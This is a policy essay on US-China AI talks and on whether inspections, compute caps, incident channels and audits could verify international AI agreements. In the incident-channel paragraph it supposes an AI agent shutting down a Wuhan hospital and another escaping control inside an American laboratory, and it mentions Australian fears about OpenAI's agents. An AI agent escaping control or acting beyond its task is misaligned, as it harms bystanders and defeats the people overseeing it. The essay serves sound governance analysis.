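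Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious before the meeting, posting that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). China also described the talks in general terms, saying that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026).

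Treasury Secretary Bessent described more specific plans for the next exchange in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, gave the date of the next meeting as 27 November. In early December it was still unclear what, if anything, that meeting had produced. Even if the two governments shared all their testing methods, neither could tell from that whether the other was using them.

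After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that he and Xi hadn't gone into the definition. These remarks, quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), are weaker than the agreement its headline describes. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but the White House gave no content or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

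Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account didn't name any limits on military systems either.

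VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists nuclear risk, but not AI, among the topics of the joint statement by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an understanding that only one side has announced is a weak basis for inspection.

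Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor their agreement on military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Both governments could, for example, claim human control if a commander approved an operation in the morning and machines chose every target until night.

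Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody verifies that promise either, but each leader has good reason to keep it. The broader promise is more tempting to break, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries.

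The incident channel comes closest to something another state can check. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Chinese engineers would know and could see whether Washington sent a warning. But Beijing might never find out that Washington had not reported an agent that escaped control inside an American laboratory and harmed nobody in China.

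### Which disputes a verified agreement could settle

In the dispute over chips, the United States fears that China will overtake it. A verified agreement could let Chinese companies buy or rent more chips as long as registers, meters and records showed that no training run exceeded a cap. The November chip rule's exception for recommender systems is a small version of this bargain, and better monitoring might persuade Washington to extend it to other harmless uses. The cap would also have to cover Huawei's chips, because Chinese laboratories could otherwise use them for training runs above the cap.

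China would surely ask for the same cap on American laboratories. An equal cap would protect the United States from being overtaken but would also shrink its lead, so Washington's answer would help show whether it mainly wants security or to be first. Trump's recent statements suggest he would refuse.

Such a deal would still leave China worried about future supply, and inspections cannot relieve that worry. The United States could deliver a year's worth of chips in advance, but it would then find it harder to punish China for breaking the cap. Verification could address most of the American fear, but China would have to accept the commitment problem or solve it by making its own chips.

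The two countries would have to agree on what counts as copying a model before inspectors could check for it. China would have to promise that its companies will not distil American models without permission, though it regards distillation as a standard technique. That promise would also be hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verification. A single hidden file of Claude's answers would show that a company had cheated, but an inspector could search a thousand files and still not prove that it hadn't. If the companies agreed on a licence fee, auditors could check the payments against the American developer's records of use. That would address the commercial dispute, but not any fear that copying makes China stronger even when it is paid for.

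An agreement on cyber-capable models looks easier. An ally could use such a model on secure computers that keep a tamper-evident record of who used it and what for. This would reduce American fears of a leak and help the ally repair its networks. The two governments would have to decide who could read the records, because they would also reveal the ally's weak points. The arrangement would not remove any resentment the ally felt at having to ask for access.

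Australia's complaint about OpenAI's agents is probably the dispute best suited to verification. Australia fears an accident, and OpenAI has its own reasons to prevent one. An agreement could require prompt notice, outside tests of the safeguards and records of what the agents did, and Australian officials could compare each notice with the traffic on their own networks. The agreement would not decide whether Australian law applies inside an American laboratory, but Australia might care less about that once it had a reliable warning system.

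South Korea and DeepSeek have settled most of their dispute without a treaty. The regulator could judge whether DeepSeek's new handling of personal data complied with South Korean law, and presumably could have stopped the downloads again. It helped that DeepSeek, a company, was making its promise to a regulator with power over its local market. States seldom have such power over each other.

Verification would do much less to settle the dispute over European digital rules. An independent audit could show whether Brussels enforces its competition rules equally against European, Chinese and American companies, which would answer one American complaint. But Google's fines and the proposed levy are already public, and Washington's objection is that Europe should not impose them. On political speech, the two sides could agree on which posts a platform had removed and still disagree about whether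 it should have removed them.

### When inspection becomes the dispute

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in 2025 and pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. A location check lets a foreign organisation learn about a chip's whereabouts after the sale, so the owner has some reason to wonder what else it can learn. If the United States made such checks a condition of sale, a method meant to calm one dispute could start another over spying.

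Even talking carries some of this risk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend the safety talks because they offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it would also give China a good reason to send officials who know very little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns more generally that cooperation between rivals carries risks, but it also says cooperation has a role in managing the dangers of AI.

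Sovereignty is a separate objection, because a government may refuse foreign inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that China allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to conduct inspections alongside Chinese nuclear authorities, and suggests this as a precedent for AI. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, while an agreement on training compute would have to deal with data centres that also serve the armed forces. The United States might object just as strongly. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration seems very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

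The way inspections are carried out could ease some of these objections. Engineers from both countries could build the monitoring equipment together, so that neither had to trust a sealed device made by the other. Shih and colleagues discuss how to advance research that both sides trust. Each country could also accept the same number of visits. If only China had to admit inspectors, it might see them as a mark of inferior rank, and an agreement meant to improve security could then create a dispute over status.

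False alarms could still revive the dispute. Suppose inspectors visit 500 data centres, one of which hides a forbidden training run. Each inspection has a 90% chance of detecting a real breach and a 2% chance of a false alarm at an innocent site. The inspectors should expect about ten false alarms, so each alarm has only about an 8% chance of being real. To find out whether an alarm is real, they would have to ask the owner for a closer look, and an innocent owner with military or commercial secrets on the same computers would have good reason to refuse.
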